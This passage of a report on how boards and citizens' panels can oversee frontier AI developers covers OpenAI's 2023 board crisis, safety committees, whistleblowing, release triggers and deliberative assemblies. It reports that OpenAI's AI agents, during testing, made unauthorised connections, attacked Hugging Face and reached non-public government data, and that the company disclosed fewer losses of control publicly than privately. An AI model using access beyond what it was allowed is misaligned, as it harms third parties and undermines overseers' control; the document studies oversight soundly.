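Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

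The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024, but not the full report. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require them to remove him. It also found that they had acted without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

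The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. If a board stops believing what its chief executive says about safety, it has lost its main source of information, whether or not it thinks any particular product is dangerous.

The episode also shows that a board needs other people's support as well as information. The directors depended on employees who could leave and on investors who could hire those employees, but they gave both groups almost no evidence for their decision. A board's hard decision is more likely to last if the board can show others the reasons for it.

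### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits within the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the authority to delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. That October, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that, according to Stokel-Walker, lets the committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The Foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

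The committee doesn't normally decide whether to release a model, though. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a designated alternative decides whether it is safe enough.

This default matters a lot for lay overseers. If the chief executive can release a model unless the committee steps in, a release goes ahead whenever the committee doesn't know of a reason to stop it. Suppose a company proposes ten releases that ought to wait, and the committee would hear about the problem in only two of them. If it can only halt releases, it stops those two. If releases need its approval, as in the invented case, it can refuse all ten until management explains the test results. However, safe models also have to wait for those explanations.

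The best argument for OpenAI's design is its legal basis. When directors of the commercial company make safety and security decisions, they must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, regards this as the most important of the 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained. In the invented case, a chief executive who acted for shareholders tolerated five times as much avoidable risk as the committee did. A director who followed OpenAI's rule would not have this bias. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor cited by LAist, thinks the deal is meant to give the committee a "pretty active role".

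The main argument against it is that the Foundation and the company share most of their directors. The terms described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required only that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, be off the company's board within a year. The chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning, so the committee isn't entirely lay. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that the company doesn't have to publish much, so outsiders can't easily tell how well it governs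 itself.

Anthropic's main safeguard, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, is further from the decisions. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

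Two advantages of this design are that the trustees don't profit from a release and that ordinary shareholder votes don't decide who holds most board seats. The founders' votes may also protect the company from outside investors who want it to move faster. Lay trustees are probably better at choosing directors than at judging models.

Trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to instruct the chief executive. That could take longer than the release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave such a release to the board. He called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees. The founders' votes are a safeguard only while the founders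 put safety ahead of the value of their shares.

### What developers promise, and a stricter test

Most developers promise less than these two. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For oversight by a board-level risk committee, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25%, because its board received reports and approved policy changes but had no such committee. The other nine scored 10% or less.

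Anthropic scored highest for having an oversight body outside the board. It got 75% for its trust, which received the company's reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. Google DeepMind scored 10% and the other ten companies scored zero. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but few gave the board a clear part in that process.

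These scores measure what companies wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that what companies actually do may differ. OpenAI had one of the two best scores for board oversight, but its AI agents attacked Hugging Face the following July.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for answers that are harder to fake. It asks every developer to state publicly who inside the company can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A proper answer would name a person, give the date the arrangement began and a number that someone else can measure, and describe a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. "We have not yet stopped anything" would also be an acceptable answer if it were true.

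They propose three measures:

- *A record of each important decision*, written before anyone acts on it. It names who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and who decided. The public sees a summary that names the decision-maker, but only the supervisor sees the challengers' names, so junior staff can object safely.
- *A supervisor inside each company*, paid from a pooled fund, who can halt a short published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability or letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox.
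- *Two published times for every new model*, one for building it and one for an independent team to complete a review that it defined beforehand.

The two times could be particularly useful to lay directors, who can compare them without understanding the review. If a company finishes a model every four months and a full review takes six, reviewers fall behind by one model a year. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to commit in advance to what reviewers must finish before the next step begins. They don't treat any particular gap between the two times as dangerous, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality.

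A company could publish all this next week without anyone's permission, but the supervisor's power to stop it would need a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that none of the theories they draw on shows that the measures will work. They also insist on one named person, which doesn't suit a committee well, though a committee could publish how each member voted.

### Expert directors in other fields

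The White House accord requires members of board committees to be independent, but doesn't require them to know anything about AI. Research on company accounts suggests this may be the wrong priority. In 2005, Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha compared 159 American companies that had to correct their published accounts with 159 similar ones that hadn't. The independence of the board and its audit committee made no difference. But companies with an independent financial expert on either were much less likely to have had to correct their accounts.

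The kind of expertise seems to matter. Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu studied how share prices moved when companies appointed 702 new outside directors to audit committees. Prices rose when the new member had accounting experience, but not when the new member had only broader financial experience, and the gains were concentrated among companies that already had good governance. A 2014 study by Patrick Badolato, Dain Donelson and Matthew Ege found that financial experts were associated with less manipulation of accounts only on committees whose members also had high status compared with the company's managers.

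This is discouraging for the hypothetical committee's computer scientist, whose knowledge of databases relates to frontier AI roughly as running a company relates to accounting.

The evidence from banks is more mixed. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum studied 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks and found that banks with less competent boards lost more in the 2008 crisis. But Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. Those experts may have understood the risks and accepted them for the shareholders' sake, as an expert director at an AI company could.

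Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli rated more than 70 American banks on the strength of their risk management. The rating covered the chief risk officer's seniority and pay, whether the board's risk committee had an experienced independent member, and how often the committee met. Banks that rated well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Lehman Brothers, which failed in 2008, had a distinguished Wall Street economist, Henry Kaufman, as chair of its risk committee, but the committee met only twice a year in 2006 and 2007.

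Ge Bai and Ranjani Krishnan found that Californian nonprofit hospitals with no physician on the board scored 3 to 5 percentage points lower on three of four measures of care. All of these studies compare organisations that chose their own directors, so some of the differences may arise because well-run organisations attract better people.

One expert is therefore probably better than none, but she isn't enough. If her colleagues always follow her, the committee is only as reliable as she is. Suppose she is right 80% of the time. A second expert who is equally good and independent will disagree with her 32% of the time, and the lay members can use those disagreements to decide when to ask for outside help. When the two agree, they are right 94% of the time. With a third expert who is also as good and independent, a majority of the three would be right 90% of the time. Three independent experts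 would be hard to find in a field where most have worked for the same few companies.

### How boards learn of trouble

Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the chairs of more than 700 American hospital boards and published the results in 2010. At hospitals with poor quality scores, 58% of chairs thought their hospital was better than a typical one, and none thought it was worse.

In a 1984 article on how Congress supervises government agencies, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for an overseer to find out more. In a police patrol, the overseer inspects a sample of the agency's work on her own initiative, looking for problems. In a fire alarm system, she sets up rules that let other people notice problems and complain to her. They argued that Congress prefers fire alarms because an overseer on patrol spends most of her time on conduct that nobody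 objects to.

Suppose the invented company runs 1,000 internal tests a year, and something seriously wrong happens in five of them. If the committee's staff read 50 test logs at random, they have about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five. Now suppose three employees notice each incident, and each has a 10% chance of telling the committee. The committee then has a 79% chance of hearing about at least one incident. If fear of retaliation cuts each employee's chance of speaking up to 2%, the committee's chance falls to 26%.

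Employees have reason to fear reporting fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). But 82% of the employees the researchers could name lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Rewards seem to encourage reporting. In health care, where the law gives whistleblowers a share of any money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

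It also matters who receives the complaint. In 2001, Sherron Watkins, an executive at Enron, warned the chief executive about the company's accounts, and the company asked its usual law firm to investigate. American law now requires audit committees to have their own confidential channel for complaints about accounting. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for letting staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and promising to protect them, but those reports went to an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The hypothetical committee should have such reports sent to its chair as well.

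California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, and to share the reports and their responses with directors every quarter. However, the law's main whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so another engineer who happens to find a problem may not be protected. According to O'Melveny, the law also requires large developers to report regularly to California's Office of Emergency Services on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A board committee could easily ask for copies of these reports.

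Directors shouldn't treat a low number of internal reports as good news. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Those with noticeably more reports later faced about 7% fewer lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements.

Outsiders can also point out possible violations. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, quoted in Fortune (2026), said that the law requires a company, at a minimum, to adopt a voluntary safety plan of its choice and communicate honestly about it. But outsiders can use only what the company has made public.

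Fire alarms, which rely on complaints from the people affected, work less well for AI than for government agencies. A farmer knows when an official has treated him badly, but nobody outside the company feels the effect of a flaw in an unreleased model. Patrols, or routine inspections, are therefore more important here, and lay members can't carry them out alone. They need their own staff, perhaps two or three engineers who can read any test log and whom management can't dismiss. The lay members should also meet the auditor and the head of safety without the chief executive in the room. In a study of American banks, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better in the 2008 crisis than those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive.

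Directors may have a legal duty to set up a system for hearing about major risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Managers had seen repeated positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no regular way of hearing about food safety. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to their company's business, and Delaware law also governs OpenAI and Anthropic.

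### Who learned of the 2026 incidents, and when

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a gap of about two months before the Hugging Face attack. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic from its AI agents. Nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. A fire alarm that relied on staff to raise concerns would probably have failed in May, because an engineer who thinks a signal is minor has no reason to report it. A rule that staff must report every unauthorised connection to the committee's engineers might have worked, because nobody would have needed to recognise the danger first.

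The July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later, so the victim found the problem before OpenAI's monitoring did.

Citing the same complaint, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The BBC reported the intrusion about three months later, on 23 September, in an article cited in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate suit by four nonprofits against five AI developers.

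Part of California's case against OpenAI concerns the difference between the company's private and public disclosures. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control over its AI agents but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These are OpenAI's own reports of what happened in testing, and most may not have been attacks on anyone. A board could usefully ask how many of these incidents its safety committee had heard about, how soon, and from whom.

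The suit's first claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards and letting its AI agents into other people's systems. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community. The California Department of Justice also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. No court had ruled on any of this by mid-November.

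California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI companies, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count many more if it treated each misled customer as a separate violation. California also wants court orders that could cost OpenAI far more.

The OpenAI Foundation is a defendant alongside the company it controls. Its directors may therefore have to show what they asked about testing and what answers they got.

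The attack also shows a limit of the hypothetical committee's veto. The attack happened during testing, with experimental models that OpenAI hadn't released, so a committee that controls only releases could have blocked every release that year without preventing it.

### Powers in order of severity

A board whose only power is drastic will rarely use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors went straight to dismissing the chief executive. Bank supervisors also have milder powers, arranged in what Rosenbacke and colleagues describe as a ladder. They ask a question, then give a warning, then an order, and they use the lower rungs about a thousand times as often as the top one.

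The hypothetical committee could ask the full board for a similar set of powers.

| Power, from mildest to most severe | What the members need to know before using it |
|---|---|
| Demand a written answer or a document by a set date | Only that something is missing |
| Order an outside test at the company's expense | Which claim the decision depends on |
| Allow a release with conditions, such as a trial with 1,000 users | Which uses are risky, so they need their adviser |
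| Delay a release | Whether the avoidable risk is above their threshold |
| Stop internal use, testing or further training | Whether the model is dangerous even inside the company |
| Report the problem to a regulator | Whether management has refused to fix it |
| Recommend that the board replace the chief executive | Whether they can still believe him, and who could run the company the next day |

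Lay members need very little technical knowledge to use the first two powers, which give them the information they need to use the others. If management ignores a question about the filter that blocks requests for help with viruses, the members can order a test of the filter. If management then refuses the testers access, the members have a reason for delay that they can explain to staff and investors. OpenAI's directors couldn't give either group such an explanation when they fired Sam Altman in 2023.

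The mild powers work only if management believes the committee would use the severe ones. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years before it collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The regulator had used many of its powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it never used the strongest.

### Fixing the triggers beforehand

A committee that waits until launch week to decide what would justify a delay will be under great pressure to let the launch go ahead, because the company may already have booked the advertising and promised the model to customers. The committee can instead agree beforehand on a trigger, a rule that a particular result leads to a particular action. For most of the trading day, for example, American stock exchanges will halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7%, so nobody has to argue during a panic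 about whether the fall is serious.

Suppose the committee decides in advance to delay the release if outside testers get past the virus filter more than twice in 100 attempts. This rule will delay the release about 8% of the time if the filter's true failure rate is 1%, and 88% of the time if the true rate is 5%. An adviser has to supply these percentages, but a lay member can decide for herself whether she accepts that balance between needless delays and missed dangers.

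In June, the testers succeed four times. The chief executive argues that four isn't many and that five would be a more reasonable limit. With that limit, the committee would catch a filter with a 5% failure rate only 38% of the time. The change sounds small, and a committee without a fixed rule might well agree to it.

Few developers set themselves such rules. Stelling and colleagues found none that had published a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. No company scored above 50% for its commitment to pause development if safeguards fell short, and eight of the 12 scored 25% or less. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as a pause.

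Triggers can also fail. In the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open, hoping they would recover, which increased the eventual losses. A 1991 law therefore requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. But capital turned out to be a late sign of trouble, and after 2007 many banks were beyond saving by the time they reached the trigger. A company can also design its tests to stay just below a limit, or write the trigger so narrowly that nothing reaches it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that rules only move discretion to whoever defines and measures the trigger.

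The committee can guard against some of this by having its own staff do the measuring and by adding triggers that take effect when information is missing. For example, the release date could move back one day for every day the full test results are late, so managers would delay their own release by keeping members uninformed.

The committee should be able to override a trigger, because a test might turn out to be faulty. It could require four of its five members to agree, with their names and reasons in a record that the auditor can read. It could also allow a trigger to be tightened at any time but loosened only for the next model, so that nobody can relax the rule to get the current model released.

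## Convening a panel of ordinary citizens

The committee's threshold depends on its members' estimate that a serious failure would cost $1,000 billion. Most of the people a failure would hurt had no part in choosing that figure. The committee could commission a poll, but Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls give only a broad indication of what the public thinks of different proposals. Most respondents would be putting a price on a catastrophe they had considered for a few seconds. A citizens' panel gives a small group days or weeks to hear evidence and argue about it before answering, but the people who run the panel have many chances to influence the answer.

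### Who controls each step

Whoever pays for the panel normally writes the question the panel will answer. A company that asks "How can we release this model safely?" has already assumed that it will release the model. The committee could reduce this problem by letting the panel change the question after its first day.

The organisers draw the members by lot, a method political scientists call sortition. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, argues on Denizen's *Citizens' Assemblies* podcast that this removes the influence of campaign money and re-election.

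People invited by lottery can decline to take part. Suppose the organisers write to 10,000 people, 2,000 of whom are very worried about AI. If 10% of the worried people volunteer and 2.5% of the others do, there are 200 volunteers from each group. If a second draw from these volunteers balances only age, sex and region, about half the panel will probably be very worried, compared with a fifth of the public. The organisers can correct for this if they ask volunteers about their opinions before the second draw.

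Small panels can also leave out whole groups by chance. A group that makes up 10% of the public has a 39% chance of having no member on a panel of nine, but almost no chance of being left out of a panel of 100. Somebody also has to check the recruiters. In 2018, the organisers of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly discovered that one recruiter had filled seven places through personal contacts.

The person who writes the briefing may influence the panel more than anyone in the room. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest, and reported in 2003 that the jurors' attitudes changed more while gathering information than while discussing it. A single jury of 12 people is weak evidence, but there is also a clear case of a bad briefing. In 2007, the British government hired a research firm to run public discussions about new nuclear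 power stations. Greenpeace complained, and the market research industry's standards board found some of the material misleading or unbalanced enough to risk leading people towards a particular answer.

In the invented case, nearly all the source material for a briefing comes from the company. The committee could have its adviser write the first draft and let the chief executive and the head of safety each object to any sentence. If they can't agree on the wording, the panel should see both versions.

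Choosing the expert witnesses is just as delicate. If nine specialists in ten agree and the organisers invite one from each side, the field will look evenly split to the panel. If they invite witnesses in proportion, the panel may hear little from a minority that turns out to be right. Neither rule is neutral, so the members should know how opinion in the field divides and be able to call witnesses of their own. They will still have to tell good experts from bad ones by outward signs, but the organisers will not have made that judgment for them.

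Facilitators control the time during questioning and discussion, so they can cut off an awkward exchange or let one confident member dominate. The panel should be able to recall witnesses and ask for written answers, though it cannot itself force a company to hand over documents. If staff draft the final report, the members need to vote on each recommendation and be able to record their dissent.

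Whoever receives the panel's report decides what to do with it. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter". The 150 members made 149 proposals in 2020. Macron rejected three at once, and his government later weakened or dropped many others. The committee could make a more modest promise that is easier to keep. Within 30 days, it would either adopt the panel's answer or publish its reasons for not doing so.

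### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The closest precedent for lay people judging a dangerous new technology comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976, Harvard wanted to refit a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Some Harvard biologists objected, and Nobel prizewinners argued on each side.

The city council held two hearings. MIT's film *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) shows the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who didn't understand it. According to Cambridge Day (2026), people asked whether there was zero risk, and the scientists answered in probabilities, which was poorly received. The council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, Science for the People's *Current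 Opinion* reported at the time. The moratorium eventually lasted about six months.

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members of a review board himself rather than by lottery. In his August 1976 letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained why he had rejected two other designs. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would become a contest to sway the neutral ones. He decided against a board of scientists because scientists were the people in dispute, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views.

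He appointed nine people (seven, according to Cambridge Day's anniversary account). They included a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy. None did biological research. But they weren't typical residents. Two were doctors, one of them an infectious disease specialist, and two had sat on the city council.

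Sullivan kept much of the control. He limited the board to one question, whether research at the P3 safety level, the second-highest of four, might harm public health in the city. This left out whether anyone should alter genes at all. The board could hire scientific consultants only with his approval. It could ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for reports, but the letter gave it no way to make them comply. It was to advise the city's health commissioner, whom Sullivan had also named its chairman.

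The members met twice a week for four months, about 100 hours in total by most accounts, and heard arguments from both sides as a jury would. They agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under the federal guidelines of the National Institutes of Health, with some extra precautions. The Harvard Crimson reported that the board took many of these precautions from other groups' studies. The board therefore had to understand several safety systems that specialists had already proposed and decide which parts Cambridge should insist on, which is much easier for lay people than inventing a system themselves.

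The city made the recommendations law in 1977. According to the National Library of Medicine, its rules went further than the federal ones. For example, they required specific safety training for workers, and the universities' biohazard committees had to include laboratory technicians as well as scientists. The city also created a permanent committee to enforce the rules. That December, after the board had dissolved, three former members used what they had learned to advise the new committee on how to monitor the research, as Dahl (1977) reported in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*.

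Two Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, told the Crimson that the board's work had impressed them. This is good evidence that the members understood the subject and treated both sides fairly, because experts who lose a dispute don't usually praise the people who decided it. It is harder to say whether the decision was right. Nobody has linked a public health crisis to this research in 50 years, so a ban would probably have been a mistake. But places without Cambridge's extra rules had no crisis either, so those rules may not have prevented anything. According to Cambridge Day, the supporters of the research had both the more polished argument and the better data, so the case can't show whether the board would have followed the polish or the data if they had conflicted.

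The rules didn't drive the work away from Cambridge. Biogen opened a laboratory there in 1983, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. Its clear procedure apparently helped attract them.

The committee would find this hard to repeat because the scientists stopped the disputed work while the board studied it, and the board could start from detailed federal guidelines. Frontier AI has no equally settled set of rules, and a model could be out of date after four months.

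### Danish consensus conferences

The Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, developed a quicker method in 1987. It gathered about 14 lay people and gave them two weekends to learn the subject and write their own questions. They then helped choose the experts, questioned them in public for a day or two, and wrote a report in which the experts could correct only factual mistakes.

Danish panels therefore had much more say over the questions than the Cambridge board did, but much less time to study the answers. After the first conference, on gene technology, parliament excluded work on genetically modified animals from a national research programme. Parliament also funded the Danish Board, but withdrew the money after 2011. A foundation now carries on the work.

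### What members learn, and whether they decide better

There is good evidence that panel members learn something from taking part. In a study published in 2011, Kevin Esterling, Michael Neblo and David Lazer randomly assigned constituents to read a briefing on immigration and discuss it online with their member of Congress, to read the briefing only, or to do neither. Those in the discussion group learned the most. People may study harder when they expect to use what they learn.

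Participants' opinions can also change. In 2019, James Fishkin and his colleagues gathered about 520 American voters for a long weekend and surveyed about 840 others as a control group. Republicans and Democrats at the event moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most, while the control group changed much less.

The design of a discussion affects which way participants' opinions shift. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss subjects such as climate change in separate groups. Most liberals became more liberal and most conservatives more conservative. These groups had no experts, no balanced briefing and nobody from the other side.

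Panel members can learn true facts about a model and still give them the wrong weight. Few studies measure whether panels reach better decisions, because most of the questions panels consider have no answer that researchers can look up. In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires, using questions with known answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The average of four small groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual guesses. But in the experiment where people judged AI debates on unfamiliar technical subjects, discussion among the judges didn't improve their accuracy. Discussion may help mostly when different members each know part of the answer, and may help little when nobody in the room can tell, for example, whether a virus filter works.

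Panels on AI have become more common. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, lists the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California among current efforts. He writes that public input produces better policy, but the main figure he gives is for trust. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, credits new ways of consulting the public with helping to raise citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Taiwan also changed its government and handled the first year of Covid-19 unusually well in that period, and without a control group, the effect of consultation can't be separated from the effects of those events.

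In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that this model gave less biased answers than the standard model in some areas. This suggests that public input can improve a model, although the participants proposed and voted on statements online and didn't deliberate together. In 2025, Anthropic also had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 users in a week. Such interviews can show what many people want, but each person answers without hearing anyone disagree.

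### Three proposals for AI

In September 2026, soon after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for slower AI development, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed a global citizens' assembly to help achieve this. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale. She and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at their post, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes. No hunter prefers the hare, so he chases it only when he doubts that the others will stay.

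Suppose slowing down together is worth 10 to each developer, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down while a rival races is worth nothing. A developer should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all its rivals will. If it has five rivals and each is 80% likely to keep to the agreement, the chance that all five do is 33%, so it races. If monitoring makes each rival 95% likely to keep to the agreement, the chance that all five do rises to 77%, and the developer slows down without being forced to.

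Landemore and Tang conclude that the developers need verification and a witness all sides find credible. Embedded evaluators can do some of the verification, but because the developers engage them and set the risk thresholds they use, their reports won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

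Their argument depends on the payoffs. If racing while everyone else slows down were worth 12, a developer would do better by racing even when it was sure the others would slow down, so assurance would no longer be enough. A company or government that expects a short lead to bring lasting dominance may well see the race that way. The assembly would also need evaluators it could trust, since its members couldn't tell from raw data whether a company was keeping its promise.

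Landemore had set out a broader plan a month earlier. First, AI systems would consult a large part of the world's population and draft a statement of what people want AI to do and never do. People would then deliberate online with AI facilitators, and finally national and local assemblies would feed into a global one. She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Her slower human stages are essential because the companies under discussion would own the tools that summarised it.

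Some developers train their models to follow a "constitution", a document that sets out the values a model should have. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 people, drawn by lot for two-year terms, choose three constitutions. A model would have to follow one of them to qualify for federal contracts. Developers could refuse and give up the contracts.

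The council would select constitutions but not write them. Candidate constitutions would come from AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures. Before choosing, council members would spend three months being briefed on material compiled by experts in government and industry. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, would probably help to compile and vet that material. It would also analyse the candidates, test models trained on them, and call the council back if the technology changed.

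This division of work is sensible in principle, because choosing between finished documents is easier than drafting one. But the testing body would have great influence over the 100 people, who would depend on it for almost everything they knew about the subject, and industry would both help to write the briefing and submit candidates. Frazier calls the proposal a sketch. One fix would be to let the council spend its own budget on critics of the testing body and industry.

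The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to connect many local panels to international decisions. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises the white paper that the campaign's supporters published in July 2026 for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The supporters want community assemblies around the world and "docking points" in official bodies, where officials commit to hear and respond to the assemblies' findings. Connected by Data, the campaign's interim secretariat, proposed in its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that assemblies report to the 2027 Dialogue.

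This addresses the step that failed in France. A report is of little use if nobody has agreed to respond to it. The approach also leaves considerable power with whoever merges hundreds of local reports into a few pages for diplomats. The campaign held workshops in September on a common toolkit, which would make the reports easier to combine, but a mistake in its briefing material would reach every assembly that used it.

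### Objections and replies

Choosing panel members by lottery makes them difficult to bribe or lobby, because nobody knows beforehand who they will be. Supporters sometimes overstate this protection. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that random selection shields a panel against capture, but a company that wants a particular answer doesn't need to reach the members if it can write their briefing. An independent group could approve the material and publish it before the panel meets, so that outsiders have time to find mistakes.

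Panels are also slow. DemocracyNext argues on its *AI governance* page that making time to deliberate may slow things down just enough to reach decisions that are legitimate and take safety into account. That is reasonable for a law, but much less so while an AI agent is breaking into other companies' systems. Xiyue (2026) notes in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that an emergency calls for a quick response, while democratic legitimacy requires officials to act within limits the public has accepted. A panel could help set those limits before an emergency.

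In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against giving panels the power to decide, because everyone else would have to defer to them blindly. Members start out resembling the public, but they change their minds as they learn and may end up thinking differently from it. Other citizens haven't heard the evidence, so they can't assume that they would have reached the same conclusion. They also didn't choose the members and can't remove them. Lafont would use panels to challenge officials and start public debates, but the panels would still have to convince the public.

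One reply is to let everyone vote on the result. In 2017, 64% of the members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. A year later, 66% of voters voted to repeal the constitutional ban. Another reply is to give voters the panel's reasons as well as its verdict. In Oregon, panels of about 20 voters have studied ballot measures and written a page on each for the official voters' pamphlet. John Gastil and his colleagues found in experiments that people who read such a page knew more about the measure, so any who followed the panel weren't deferring entirely blindly.

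Neither reply helps if a panel's decision on a model binds everyone at once. The public now defers to chief executives, who usually explain less, which is a good argument for having a panel but not for making its decisions binding. The hypothetical committee avoids most of Lafont's objection if it treats the panel's answer as advice and publishes the reasons on both sides.

Epistocrats, who want political power to depend on knowledge, object instead that a panel of ordinary citizens may be incompetent. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that just as a defendant shouldn't go to prison because jurors ignored the evidence or couldn't understand it, nobody should have to live under an incompetent body's high-stakes decisions. Whether to release an AI system that could kill people who had no vote on it is a high-stakes decision. Brennan also doubts that discussion reliably makes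 people wiser.

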